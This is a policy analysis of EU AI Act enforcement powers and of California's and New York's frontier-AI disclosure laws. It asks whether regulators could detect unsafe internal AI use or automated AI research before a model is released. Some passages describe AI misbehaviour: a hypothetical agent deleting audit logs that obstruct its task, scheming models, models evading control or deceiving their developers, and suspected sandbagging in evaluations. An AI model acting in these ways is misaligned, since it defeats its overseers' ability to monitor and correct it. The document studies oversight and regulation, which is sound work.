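# The EU AI Office's investigative powers and the disclosure laws of California and New York: which could detect unsafe internal AI use before release

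## The laws, the regulators and what they would have to detect

The European Union's AI Act, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) all place safety duties on the companies that build the most capable AI models. The EU regulator can demand documents and run its own tests on a model, while authorities in California and New York rely mainly on what developers report about themselves.

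Developers use their newest models for their own projects before releasing them, sometimes for months. Could any of these authorities find out, before a model's release, that its developer was using it dangerously, or that AI had taken over much of the developer's research?

### The three laws

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into many products, have applied since 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which takes account of the Digital Omnibus amendments to the Act, gives that date. The rules bind providers, meaning those who develop a model and place it on the EU market, wherever they have their headquarters. Providers of the most capable models, classed as models "with systemic risk", have heavier duties. A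 model is legally presumed to belong to this class once its training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). According to the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's guide to the Act, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or of learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

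National authorities enforce much of the AI Act, but *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, describes the Commission's AI Office as having sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models. The Commission could not enforce those rules for a year, until 2 August 2026, when it gained powers to request information, evaluate models and order corrective measures (Articles 91 to 93), and to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's question-and-answer page, *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) both confirm the date. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Omnibus also widened the AI Office's remit.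 According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the office now has exclusive charge of AI systems that a company builds on its own model or on a sister company's. That would include a research assistant that a developer builds on its own model for its own staff, if the Act applies to it at all.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), describes it as a set of disclosure, reporting and transparency duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the European figure. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their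 affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. The European rules have no revenue test. A company counts as a frontier developer once it begins training such a model, so the law can apply before the model is sold.

California's developers report to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), the state's disaster agency. Its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page links to a confidential portal where developers file reports of critical safety incidents and periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks they have assessed in their own internal use of their models. Cal OES cannot fine anyone under the Act. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation.

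Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 while complaining that it lacked specificity, and on 27 March 2026 she signed amendments that brought it into line with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The official text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has the same compute and revenue thresholds as SB 53 but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. It applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. Reports will go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. That office can write further reporting rules, and large frontier developers must register with it and pay its costs. As in California, the attorney general sues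 for the main penalties, which are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

### Internal use and automated AI research

Internal use, which much of the literature calls internal deployment, is the use of a model only within the company that built it, before release or without any release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) includes systems that perform tasks and generate value for the company but excludes those still under construction.

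The boundary between developing a model and using it is hard to apply, because engineers who use a half-finished model to debug its own training are doing both at once. Both state laws require developers to explain how they review risks before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines that word. Under both laws, lending a model to outsiders mainly so that they can evaluate it is not deployment, so external testers can have a model that is still legally unreleased.

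Internal use can last a long time. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it to the public. They also point to Safe Superintelligence, which says its only product will be a safe superintelligence. If the company keeps to that plan, it probably won't release any of the models it builds along the way.

In automated AI research, one kind of internal use, AI systems do some or all of the work of designing, training and testing other AI systems. At the low end, a model cleans a dataset or writes a piece of training software. At the high end, as Stix and colleagues describe it, models come up with research ideas, write the code to test them, run the experiments and merge the successful code into the company's codebase, while people mostly watch. Companies are open about wanting this. Kwon and Casper cite OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal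 of "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028".

The model a company uses internally can differ considerably from the version it sells, including in its safeguards. Companies train public models to refuse harmful requests and add filters. Internally, researchers often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Companies have legitimate reasons to allow this, since they can identify the employees using the models, and researchers who study dangerous behaviour need a model that will show it. But safeguards can also make a model less useful, so a company in a hurry has a reason to run without them, and a failure does less damage to its reputation when no customer sees it.

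Internal systems also have wider permissions than public ones. A public chatbot cannot change code on its maker's servers, but an internal research agent may be able to read and change the company's private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. Stix and colleagues raise the possibility that a model could even have permissions over its own or its successor's weights, training or oversight mechanisms. They call their comparison speculative because companies publish little about internal arrangements, and they found no public evidence of what access such systems have. Kwon and Casper state the same contrast with more certainty than the public record supports, although their account of helpful-only models matches what the Apollo researchers describe as current industry practice.

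Once a model is public, customers complain about problems, academics and competitors examine it, and journalists write about it. Internal use gives outsiders few signs of a problem. Kwon and Casper argue that it gives none, but employees talk, and a model with an internet connection can cause trouble on other people's computers. Still, only the developer's staff can ordinarily see what an internal model does.

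### Unsafe use and fast research are different problems

Regulators would have to detect at least two kinds of problem inside a lab, which leave different traces.

Whether AI use is unsafe depends on permissions, safeguards and incidents. A developer might use an unreleased model only to tidy up old code, but give it administrator credentials and turn off its monitoring because it slowed the jobs down. The model might then delete audit logs that were in the way of its task. This would clearly be unsafe, even if the model had not sped up the company's research.

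Fast automated research is defined by how much of the work AI does and how quickly progress follows. A second hypothetical developer runs its agents in sealed environments, logs every action, has a person approve each training run and has never had an incident. Its agents also design and run nine in ten experiments, and it now makes a year's worth of progress in two months, but an inspector with a safety checklist would find nothing wrong.

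Kwon and Casper argue that the second case matters outside the company because choices about internal use, which no outsider can examine, set the pace and direction of the products the public later receives. Stix and colleagues describe darker scenarios. In one, a developer unknowingly hands its research to a "scheming" model, which covertly pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the model gains resources and influence over its successors. In another, very rapid internal progress lets a company accumulate economic and political power before any government notices. These scenarios are conjectures about future systems, whereas the argument about pace requires only that AI speeds up research enough to leave outsiders with less time to prepare.

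The two problems can make each other worse. Code that arrives faster than people can read it will get less review, whatever the policy requires. Access settings, disabled monitors and incident logs can reveal unsafe use, and one bad entry may be enough. Fast research can't be detected from a single document, so an investigator would need to know how much of the work AI does and how quickly models improve, and how both have changed since an earlier period. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI generated about 90 per cent of the company's internal code. Even taken at face value, the figure is weak evidence of speed, because a company can let AI write nearly all its code and still be held up waiting for computing power or for someone to decide which experiment is worth running.

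The state laws also apply more readily to unsafe use. Their central term, catastrophic risk, means a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model doing one of several listed things, such as evading its developer's control. The second developer's year of progress in two months is not an incident, and it would meet the definition only if somebody judged that the speed itself made such an incident foreseeable.

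### Four conditions for detection

For a regulator to discover something that a developer has not volunteered, four things have to be true:

1. The law reaches the activity, including activity that precedes any release.
2. Something prompts the regulator to inquire.
3. The company has not chosen all of the evidence that the regulator sees.
4. Someone on the regulator's side can interpret that evidence in time for it to matter.

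This test is an original analysis and does not appear in any of the three laws or the works cited above. It draws heavily on Kwon and Casper, who identify three gaps in the regulation of internal use. One is unclear scope, which corresponds to legal reach. Another is that compliance is checked at fixed points while internal systems change continuously, which is largely a problem of timing. The third, information asymmetry, combines two distinct failures. A regulator may have strong powers to inspect but no reason to use them on a particular day because nobody suspects anything. It may also receive filings every quarter but have no means of checking what the company left out, and more filings would not fix this if the company wrote them all.

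Kwon and Casper also describe how these failures reinforce each other. To show that a law applies, a regulator needs facts about a model's training, capabilities and use, but it cannot compel a developer to provide them until it has shown that the law applies. Their clearest example is a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, under which officials could demand a developer's code and model weights but would first have to know which developer to ask. This problem is smaller for the most prominent companies, since it is already public knowledge that OpenAI, for example, trains large models. But outsiders don't know which unreleased models exist at a given time or what they are being used for, and Kwon and Casper point out that New York's registration duty identifies developers but not their internal systems.

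Older industries show that a regulator can meet these conditions. Kwon and Casper give the example of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. Oversight begins before a plant sells electricity, and inspectors can look at the readings themselves, rather than the operator's summary, without waiting for someone to raise an alarm. Drug companies similarly submit trial protocols to the Food and Drug Administration before they begin testing.

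People inside or outside a company can sometimes supply what a regulator lacks. A whistleblower who brings internal logs, for example, gives the regulator both a reason to investigate and evidence that the company did not select. If a developer freely discloses everything, the regulator is well informed but has detected nothing itself, and the arrangement works only while the developer stays candid.

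Time is the most restrictive of the four, because the period before release may be short. A developer filing quarterly would have filed twice in the six months before GPT-4's release. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that its developer assesses in January and then changes daily through February with new training and new tools. By March, the assessment no longer describes the system. If an authority obtained the right logs in the fifth month of a six-month window and needed three more months to interpret them, it would reach its findings two months after the model's release.

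## What the EU AI Office can demand, test and order

The Commission can investigate a provider of general-purpose AI models on its own initiative or at a national authority's request, according to one of the Act's explanatory recitals, reproduced on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 88* page. It does not have to use all its powers, from monitoring to fines, in sequence.

The AI Office and the Commission are legally one authority, because the Act's definition, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 89* page, makes any reference to the office a reference to the Commission. Articles 88 to 94 use both names. In their wording, the office monitors providers, holds talks with them and evaluates models, while the Commission demands documents and access, requests measures and imposes fines.

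### Monitoring and requests for information

Article 89 lets the AI Office take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act. This includes checking whether they follow the Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments from July 2025 that providers can use to show they meet their duties. The office doesn't need to suspect a violation or get anyone's permission. But Article 89 does not oblige providers to do anything, so monitoring probably amounts to reading public material, companies' existing filings and information sent in by others.

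Companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream providers" in the Act) have a right to complain. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 89 Monitoring Actions*, a complaint must give a contact point for the model's provider, describe the facts, and state which provisions are at issue and why. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* offers a template and promises confidential handling. But these companies normally work with released models and see little of what the developer runs in-house.

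The request for information is the first power that a provider cannot safely ignore. Under Article 91 (current text on the European Commission's *Article 91* page), the Commission can demand the documentation that providers must already draw up under Articles 53 and 55. Article 53 covers all general-purpose models, and Article 55 adds safety duties for models with systemic risk. The Commission can also demand "any additional information" it needs to assess whether the provider complies with the Act. This additional information is more useful for investigating internal use, because it could include records that the company never wrote for a regulator, such as access settings or the output of an internal monitor.

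The Commission can send a request without suspecting a breach, but it must connect its questions to a legal duty. It could probably ask how a company monitors an internal research agent by linking the question to the duty to assess and reduce systemic risk. Asking what share of the company's research is now done by AI would require a similar link, which the provider might dispute.

Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The provider must supply the information and remains responsible for it even if its lawyers answer on its behalf. The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can also ask the Commission to send a request when the panel needs information for its work.

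The company assembles its own answer to a request for information, so the request does little to protect the Commission from selective evidence. The Commission can punish an omission only if it discovers it.

Christoph (2026) notes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that, under Commission guidelines, providers that have not signed the Code of Practice will get more of these requests and have to give more detail. In May 2026, Meta was the most prominent provider that had not signed. Christoph also suggests that the AI Office send requests to every signatory at the outset, to establish a baseline before anything goes wrong.

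The AI Office may invite a provider to a "structured dialogue" before it sends a request, seeks access to a model or orders a measure. Before an evaluation, the talks can cover the company's internal testing, safeguards and other procedures for reducing systemic risk. An outsider worried about internal use would want to raise much the same subjects. The Act does not oblige the provider to take part, and the provider cannot be fined for declining, but it can then expect a formal request.

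### Two separate grounds for testing a model

The AI Office can evaluate a model for either of two purposes, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information from an Article 91 request is insufficient; or
- to investigate systemic risks at EU level from a model with systemic risk, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel.

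A compliance evaluation can cover any general-purpose model, but the Commission must first request information and be able to explain why the answer was insufficient. An investigation of systemic risk covers only the most capable models, but it requires no earlier request or sign that the provider has broken the law.

The words "in particular" make the panel's alert only one example of a trigger, so the office can also decide for itself to investigate a model for systemic risk. Christoph's summary makes the power sound narrower, because it mentions evaluation only where information is insufficient or the panel has issued an alert. The difference matters for detection because, if those were the only grounds, the office could not test a model for systemic risk until it had received an inadequate answer to an information request or an alert from the panel.

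The office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which every member state has a seat, but Article 92 does not require the Board's agreement. The Commission's request for access must then state the legal basis, purpose and reasons, set a deadline and mention the fines for refusal. The company's legal representatives must provide the access. This procedure applies only if the Act covers the model, which is doubtful before release because Article 2 refers to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

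### What access to a model includes

Article 92 itself mentions only APIs (the interfaces through which outside software reaches a model), source code and "further appropriate technical means and tools". The detail is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which the Commission adopted on 20 July. It entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the enforcement powers began to apply. The Commission may ask for:

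- access through APIs;
- "internal access", which the regulation does not define;
- the source code;
- the model's weights, the numbers that result from training and determine how the model behaves;
- the infrastructure that hosts the model; and
- the ability to inspect and change the state of the system while testers interact with it.

The AI Office may also ask for every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. This could be its most valuable request for examining internal use, since staff may have helpful-only versions of the model and tools that no customer sees. Testers with the same access could use the model as the company's researchers do, but they would not necessarily learn what those researchers had already done with it.

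The access must be appropriate to the evaluation's aims, and the Commission's decision must specify the technical means, components, conditions and deadline. The decision may also set minimum standards for performance, latency and throughput. Without them, a provider could claim to have complied while providing a connection too slow to run thousands of long tasks. The regulation separately requires providers to ensure that no technical or other constraint materially impedes the evaluation.

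The Commission can order the provider to switch off logging of the Commission's access, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. A provider that could watch the tests might work out what the testers were looking for and adjust the model's behaviour. Uuk (2026) welcomed the rule for this reason in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, a submission for the Future of Life Institute.

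Uuk also explains why testers need more than an API. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported that its 2025 tests of OpenAI's o3 model were "not robust to sandbagging". METR had limited information about the model and could not rule out that it had underperformed on purpose. Access to weights and infrastructure would not by itself solve this problem, but it would let testers look for signs of sandbagging inside the model.

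### Who does the testing

The AI Office can run an evaluation itself, or the Commission can appoint independent experts to do it. The Commission recruits experts through an open call and can keep a standing list, from which it can choose without another selection procedure. It can also appoint members of the scientific panel directly or hire evaluators under the EU's ordinary procurement rules.

Experts must be independent of AI providers. When assessing independence, the Commission must consider any shared ownership, governance, management, personnel or resources, and any earlier appointment to evaluate models for the Commission. It must also consider contracts with any AI provider over at least the previous 12 months. None of these connections automatically disqualifies an expert. Experts must declare their interests, remain independent throughout the appointment, keep what they learn confidential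 and maintain proper security.

Providers can object to an expert. The Commission may end an appointment if a change in circumstances puts the expert's independence in serious doubt, if the expert fails to protect confidential information, or if the provider's objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. (The clause on objections cites the wrong paragraph, a drafting slip that a provider's lawyers may one day enjoy.)

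Other EU agencies consider ties from further in the past. Uuk notes that the European Medicines Agency restricts experts who worked for the pharmaceutical industry in the previous three years, and that the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the previous five. But few people know how to test frontier models, and many of these people work for the companies that build the models. Uuk therefore proposed leaving past ties unrestricted until August 2028, then applying much stricter rules.

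### Orders to change or withdraw a model

The Commission can "request" measures from a provider where necessary and appropriate, under the text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine, so the request is in effect an order. The Commission may require the provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which deal mainly with documentation, copyright and the EU representatives of foreign providers;
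- reduce a risk, if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" of systemic risk at EU level; or
- restrict the model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it.

That list does not include Article 55, which contains the safety duties for models with systemic risk, so the wording gives the Commission no direct way to order a provider to do a risk assessment it has skipped. The Commission could fine the provider for the breach, restrict the model, or evaluate it and then order the provider to reduce any risk the tests reveal.

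Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model would also do little to limit internal use, because a developer could withdraw it from European customers and keep using it for its own research. An order to reduce a risk could in principle cover internal use, for example by requiring tighter permissions for a research agent, but the Commission must complete an evaluation first.

A provider of a model with systemic risk can avoid an order by offering commitments during the structured dialogue. The Commission may then make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, in which companies can promise remedies and avoid a formal finding that they broke the rules.

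The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the AI Act protects. The Commission must also have found a prima facie infringement, meaning that the provider appears on first examination to have broken the Act. The regulation's only example of such a measure is preventing a model from being "made available on the market", but the wording does not rule out other orders.

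The Commission can order interim measures only before it opens formal proceedings. If it discovered a danger after opening them, it would have to rely on Article 93. There is also some legal doubt about the power itself, because Articles 91 to 93 and 101 of the Act do not mention interim measures. A provider could argue in court that the Commission had used an implementing regulation to give itself a power that the legislature had not granted.

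### Fines

The Commission can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover for the previous year or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. It can do so if the provider intentionally or negligently infringes the relevant provisions of the Act, fails to answer a request for information properly, fails to comply with a measure, or fails to give access for an evaluation.

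The maximum fine is 3 per cent of a provider's turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a provider with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The €15 million maximum applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission must set the actual amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and take account of any commitments the provider has made.

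Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access: 1 per cent of turnover, which would be €200 million for the same company, or €7.5 million. Article 101 contains no such lower maximum. The figures may have come from Article 99(5), which sets the same ones for giving misleading information to national authorities and certification bodies.

A lower maximum fine for refusing access would have made it harder for the Commission to investigate serious breaches. A provider could have refused access and risked a €200 million fine in order to withhold evidence that would support a €600 million one. Because the maximum is the same for both, a provider can be fined as much for refusing as for the breach, although it might still refuse in the hope that the Commission would treat refusal more leniently.

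Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for written observations, which may run to 50 pages plus annexes. Once it has the findings, the provider can ask to see the Commission's file, with protection for other parties' business secrets. If the Commission imposes a fine, the provider can appeal to the Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. None of these provisions sets a deadline for the Commission's decision.

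The Commission has five years to penalise a provider, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct is continuing or repeated, from the day it stops. A request for information, a request for access, an invitation to a structured dialogue or the opening of proceedings restarts this period, normally up to a limit of ten years. The Commission could therefore punish conduct it discovered long after a model's release. This may deter providers, but it does not help the Commission discover the conduct sooner.

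### What changed between the draft and the final rules

The Commission published a draft of the implementing regulation on 12 March 2026 and took comments until 9 April. The draft gave providers at least 14 days to respond to preliminary findings, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), and the final text allows 21. The Commission adopted few of the seven changes that Uuk requested for the Future of Life Institute, but it kept the wide access powers, the logging rule and interim measures, all of which Uuk had supported.

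| What Uuk requested | In the final text? | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for experts | Partly | Experts must declare their interests and the Commission may dismiss them, but they can take a job with a provider straight afterwards |
| Interim measures after proceedings open, and express coverage of models already on the market | No | The power still ends when proceedings open, and the text does not expressly mention models already on the market |
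| Confidentiality for complainants | Not expressly | The Commission promises it on its complaints page |
| A clear basis for periodic penalty payments | No | The regulation mentions these payments but sets no grounds, procedure or maximum |
| Public summaries of evaluations, and a way for outsiders to submit evidence | No | The regulation contains neither |
| Evaluation periods that suit the complexity and risk of the model | No | The regulation sets no minimum duration |
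| Access to versions with and without safeguards | Not expressly | Employee-level access may include both |

The gap on periodic penalty payments could matter most in a dispute over access. These payments accumulate until a company complies, so they give it a reason to provide access to its model quickly. A single fine at the end of a long procedure puts much less pressure on a provider whose main aim is to delay testing until after a release. Article 101 mentions periodic payments in passing, but the Commission would have a weak legal basis for imposing one on a model provider without any rule on when it can do so or how much it can charge.

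### No power to search a model provider

The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives the Commission stronger investigative powers than the AI Act does. The Commission enforces it directly against the largest platforms and search engines, much as it enforces the AI Act against model providers. Under Article 69, the Commission can inspect a company's premises (Prighter, *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*). Its inspectors can also question the company's representatives and staff, according to the Commission's procedural rules for that law.

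The model chapter of the AI Act contains no equivalent power to inspect or interview. Articles 91 to 93 grant neither power, and the headings in Mishcon de Reya's *Section 5* cover only enforcement, monitoring, alerts, requests for information, evaluations, measures and procedural rights. Under Article 91 a company must send information through its authorised representatives, but an official cannot require an engineer who switched off a monitor to answer questions.

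The AI Office probably could not justify a visit to a developer's offices as one of the "necessary actions" for monitoring under Article 89 of the AI Act. The Digital Services Act has separate articles on monitoring and inspections, which suggests that when EU legislators want the Commission to be able to enter buildings, they grant that power explicitly. The AI Office might have a better argument that "internal access" under the implementing regulation allows its testers to work at a developer's offices, but they would be there to test a model and would have no right to search the company's records or question its staff.

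The precedent also gives some idea of how quickly enforcement might move. Christoph recalls that the Digital Services Act's rules for the largest platforms began to apply in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. It then opened cases against TikTok, AliExpress, Meta and others, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

### Inspections of systems that run on a provider's own model

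The AI Act distinguishes between models and AI systems. A system is roughly a working application, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, with a model inside it. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, gives the AI Office inspection powers over some systems.

Under the amended Article 75, as it appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Office has sole authority over systems that a company builds on its own group's model. That authority covers the company both as the system's provider and as its deployer (its user). The exceptions include products under sectoral safety law and systems for critical infrastructure and the courts, but would not normally include an internal research agent. Internal use would still have to count as "putting into service" to be covered.

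For these systems, the new Article 75a gives the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, a national body that checks whether products comply with EU law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), those authorities can carry out unannounced inspections, enter business premises to obtain evidence and start investigations on their own initiative. Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act* reported during the negotiations that member states had proposed inspection powers comparable to those in competition law.

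In the final text, AI Office inspectors can:

- enter business premises in the EU;
- examine and copy books, data and other records;
- ask staff for explanations and record the answers; and
- seal premises and records during the inspection.

If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help the inspectors, involving the police where appropriate. Where national law requires court authorisation, the judge may check that the inspection is not arbitrary or excessive but may not decide whether it is necessary.

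The AI Office can also order a company to explain its systems and to retain relevant data and documents. Articles 91 to 93 contain no such retention power for models, although a company might routinely delete evidence such as logs of an internal agent's actions.

Penalties for obstruction are also more flexible. The office can impose periodic payments to make a company submit to an inspection or answer a binding request. The wording is awkward, but on the most natural reading the maximum for each day is 5 per cent of average daily income or turnover. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, that would be about €2.7 million a day.

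The office can also send a "simple request", an option it does not have for models. The company may decline to answer, but a false or misleading reply can lead to a fine. To compel an answer, the office must make the request by formal decision.

Inspectors may enter only premises "located in the Union", a limit that matters a great deal for American developers. The general market surveillance law contains no such restriction, but the office cannot use that law instead, because a recital in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) bars it from using its general powers to circumvent the limits on its specific ones. The Omnibus also allows remote inspections and lets officials examine data "irrespective of the medium" that stores them. A visit to a developer's Paris office might therefore yield records from servers in California, but the text does not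 settle how far this access extends.

More basically, inspectors need a rule to enforce. The Act's heaviest duties for AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk, and an agent that writes code and runs machine-learning experiments does not obviously fit any of the listed categories. An agent that also rated employees' performance might, but the duties for that category do not apply until 2 December 2027. The safety duties that best fit dangerous internal use, such as assessing and reducing systemic risk, apply to models under Article 55, where the office has no right to inspect.

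Evidence from an inspection of a system might still help with a case about the model inside it, because Article 75a limits use of the information to the purposes of the AI Act, which also contains the model rules. However, inspectors must tell the company the subject and purpose of their investigation, and their questions to staff must relate to it. If the Act covers an ordinary internal research agent, one of the few duties that would clearly apply to it at present is supporting "AI literacy" among staff. A developer would surely object if inspectors used an investigation of its staff training to collect the logs of its next model.

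## What California and New York require, and what their attorneys general can compel

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to write down how they handle the worst risks, follow what they have written, and report to the state at intervals and after certain accidents. Each state's attorney general can sue developers that fail to do so, but neither law gives any state official the power to test a model. The duties are much the same in both states, although New York's do not begin until January 2027.

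### The published framework

Every large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" on its website, describing how it deals with catastrophic risk. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists the subjects that the document must cover in California, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's requirement as identical. Several of the subjects bear on models that the company has not released:

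- how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models;
- how it reviews those assessments, and its safeguards, before it decides to release a model or to use it "extensively" in-house (a word that neither law defines);
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models against theft and tampering;
- how it identifies critical safety incidents and responds to them; and
- how it makes sure that its staff follow these procedures.

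Kwon and Casper point out that the item on internal use expressly includes the risk that a model will circumvent oversight mechanisms. A developer that gives a research agent wide access to its servers should therefore have published some account of how it would handle an agent that tampered with its own monitoring.

The laws require a developer to describe its approach but set no minimum standard for it, so the description can be poor. However, the developer must then comply with its own framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its own framework faces the same maximum penalty as one that fails to file a report. California can therefore punish a company for what it did with a model as well as for what it left out of a document. The same rule gives lawyers a reason to keep frameworks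 vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

Compliance with SB 53 can depend on how a developer words its framework, as a dispute in February 2026 showed. According to Fortune (2026), a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had violated the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The model had reached the high-risk threshold, but the Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before release. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted that the wording was "ambiguous". It pointed to the safety report published with the model, where it had explained that the safeguards applied only when high cyber risk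 occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy.

OpenAI may well be right about what it originally meant. But it clarified the rule in the report it released with the disputed model, and a framework will not restrain a developer much if the developer can clarify its rules that late. The company must publish any change to its framework with its reasons, and a court would have to decide whether such a clarification counts as a change. The Midas Project could complain only because OpenAI had released the model and a report on it. If OpenAI had kept GPT-5.3-Codex for its own engineers, outsiders would have had nothing to compare the framework with.

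### The internal-use summary

The internal-use summary partly fills that gap. Large frontier developers must send the state a confidential summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. Kwon and Casper compared the two state laws with the EU's rules and a federal bill, and consider the state laws the most explicit about internal use.

SB 53 requires a summary every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer chooses and communicates to Cal OES in writing. A developer could try for a longer interval, because the law's only limit is that the schedule be "reasonable".

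The summary also depends on which assessments the company has carried out. It need not include the test results behind its conclusions, the methods or the raw incident logs, and Kwon and Casper find no mechanism in either law for checking the summary against what happens inside the company. A developer could report that it had assessed its research agents and found the risk low, and the official reading the summary would not learn how long the assessment took or whether the agents had gained new permissions since.

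The ban on false statements gives the summaries some force. Under SB 53, a frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The ban exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The RAISE Act contains a similar ban. If a company told Cal OES that people watched its agents at all times, but its records showed that the monitoring had been off for a month, the attorney general would have a fairly simple case once he obtained those records.

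### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition of catastrophic risk determines the scope of both the framework and the summary. Under SB 53 it covers any foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a model will materially contribute to harm above the law's thresholds of 50 people killed or seriously injured or $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage. The harm must arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does at least one of the following:

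- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or
- evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from information already publicly accessible in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm the model did not materially contribute to. New York uses the same definition, according to Morrison Foerster.

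The definition covers a company's in-house work because it includes the words "development" and "use", but its high threshold for harm excludes much of that work. If assessors at the hypothetical fast-moving developer looked only for weapons, cyberattacks and escapes, and found the controls sound, they could write an honest summary that never mentioned how much of the research was done by AI.

### Which incidents developers must report

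SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury; or
4. a frontier model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

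Deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it does not count. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance-industry publisher IRMI, gives New York's wording of the last three items, which matches California's.

Every item except deception requires harm that has already occurred. If an agent breaks out of a test environment and operates on the internet for a week, that is not a reportable loss of control unless someone is hurt. The deception item is therefore the most likely to cover problems inside a lab before a release, but it has several conditions, and a developer can dispute each one.

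The hypothetical agent that deletes audit logs because they obstruct its task has certainly interfered with monitoring. But the developer could argue that the agent deceived nobody, and that an agent assigned to clean up old code had not increased the risk of a catastrophe. If the developer is right on either point, it doesn't have to file a report.

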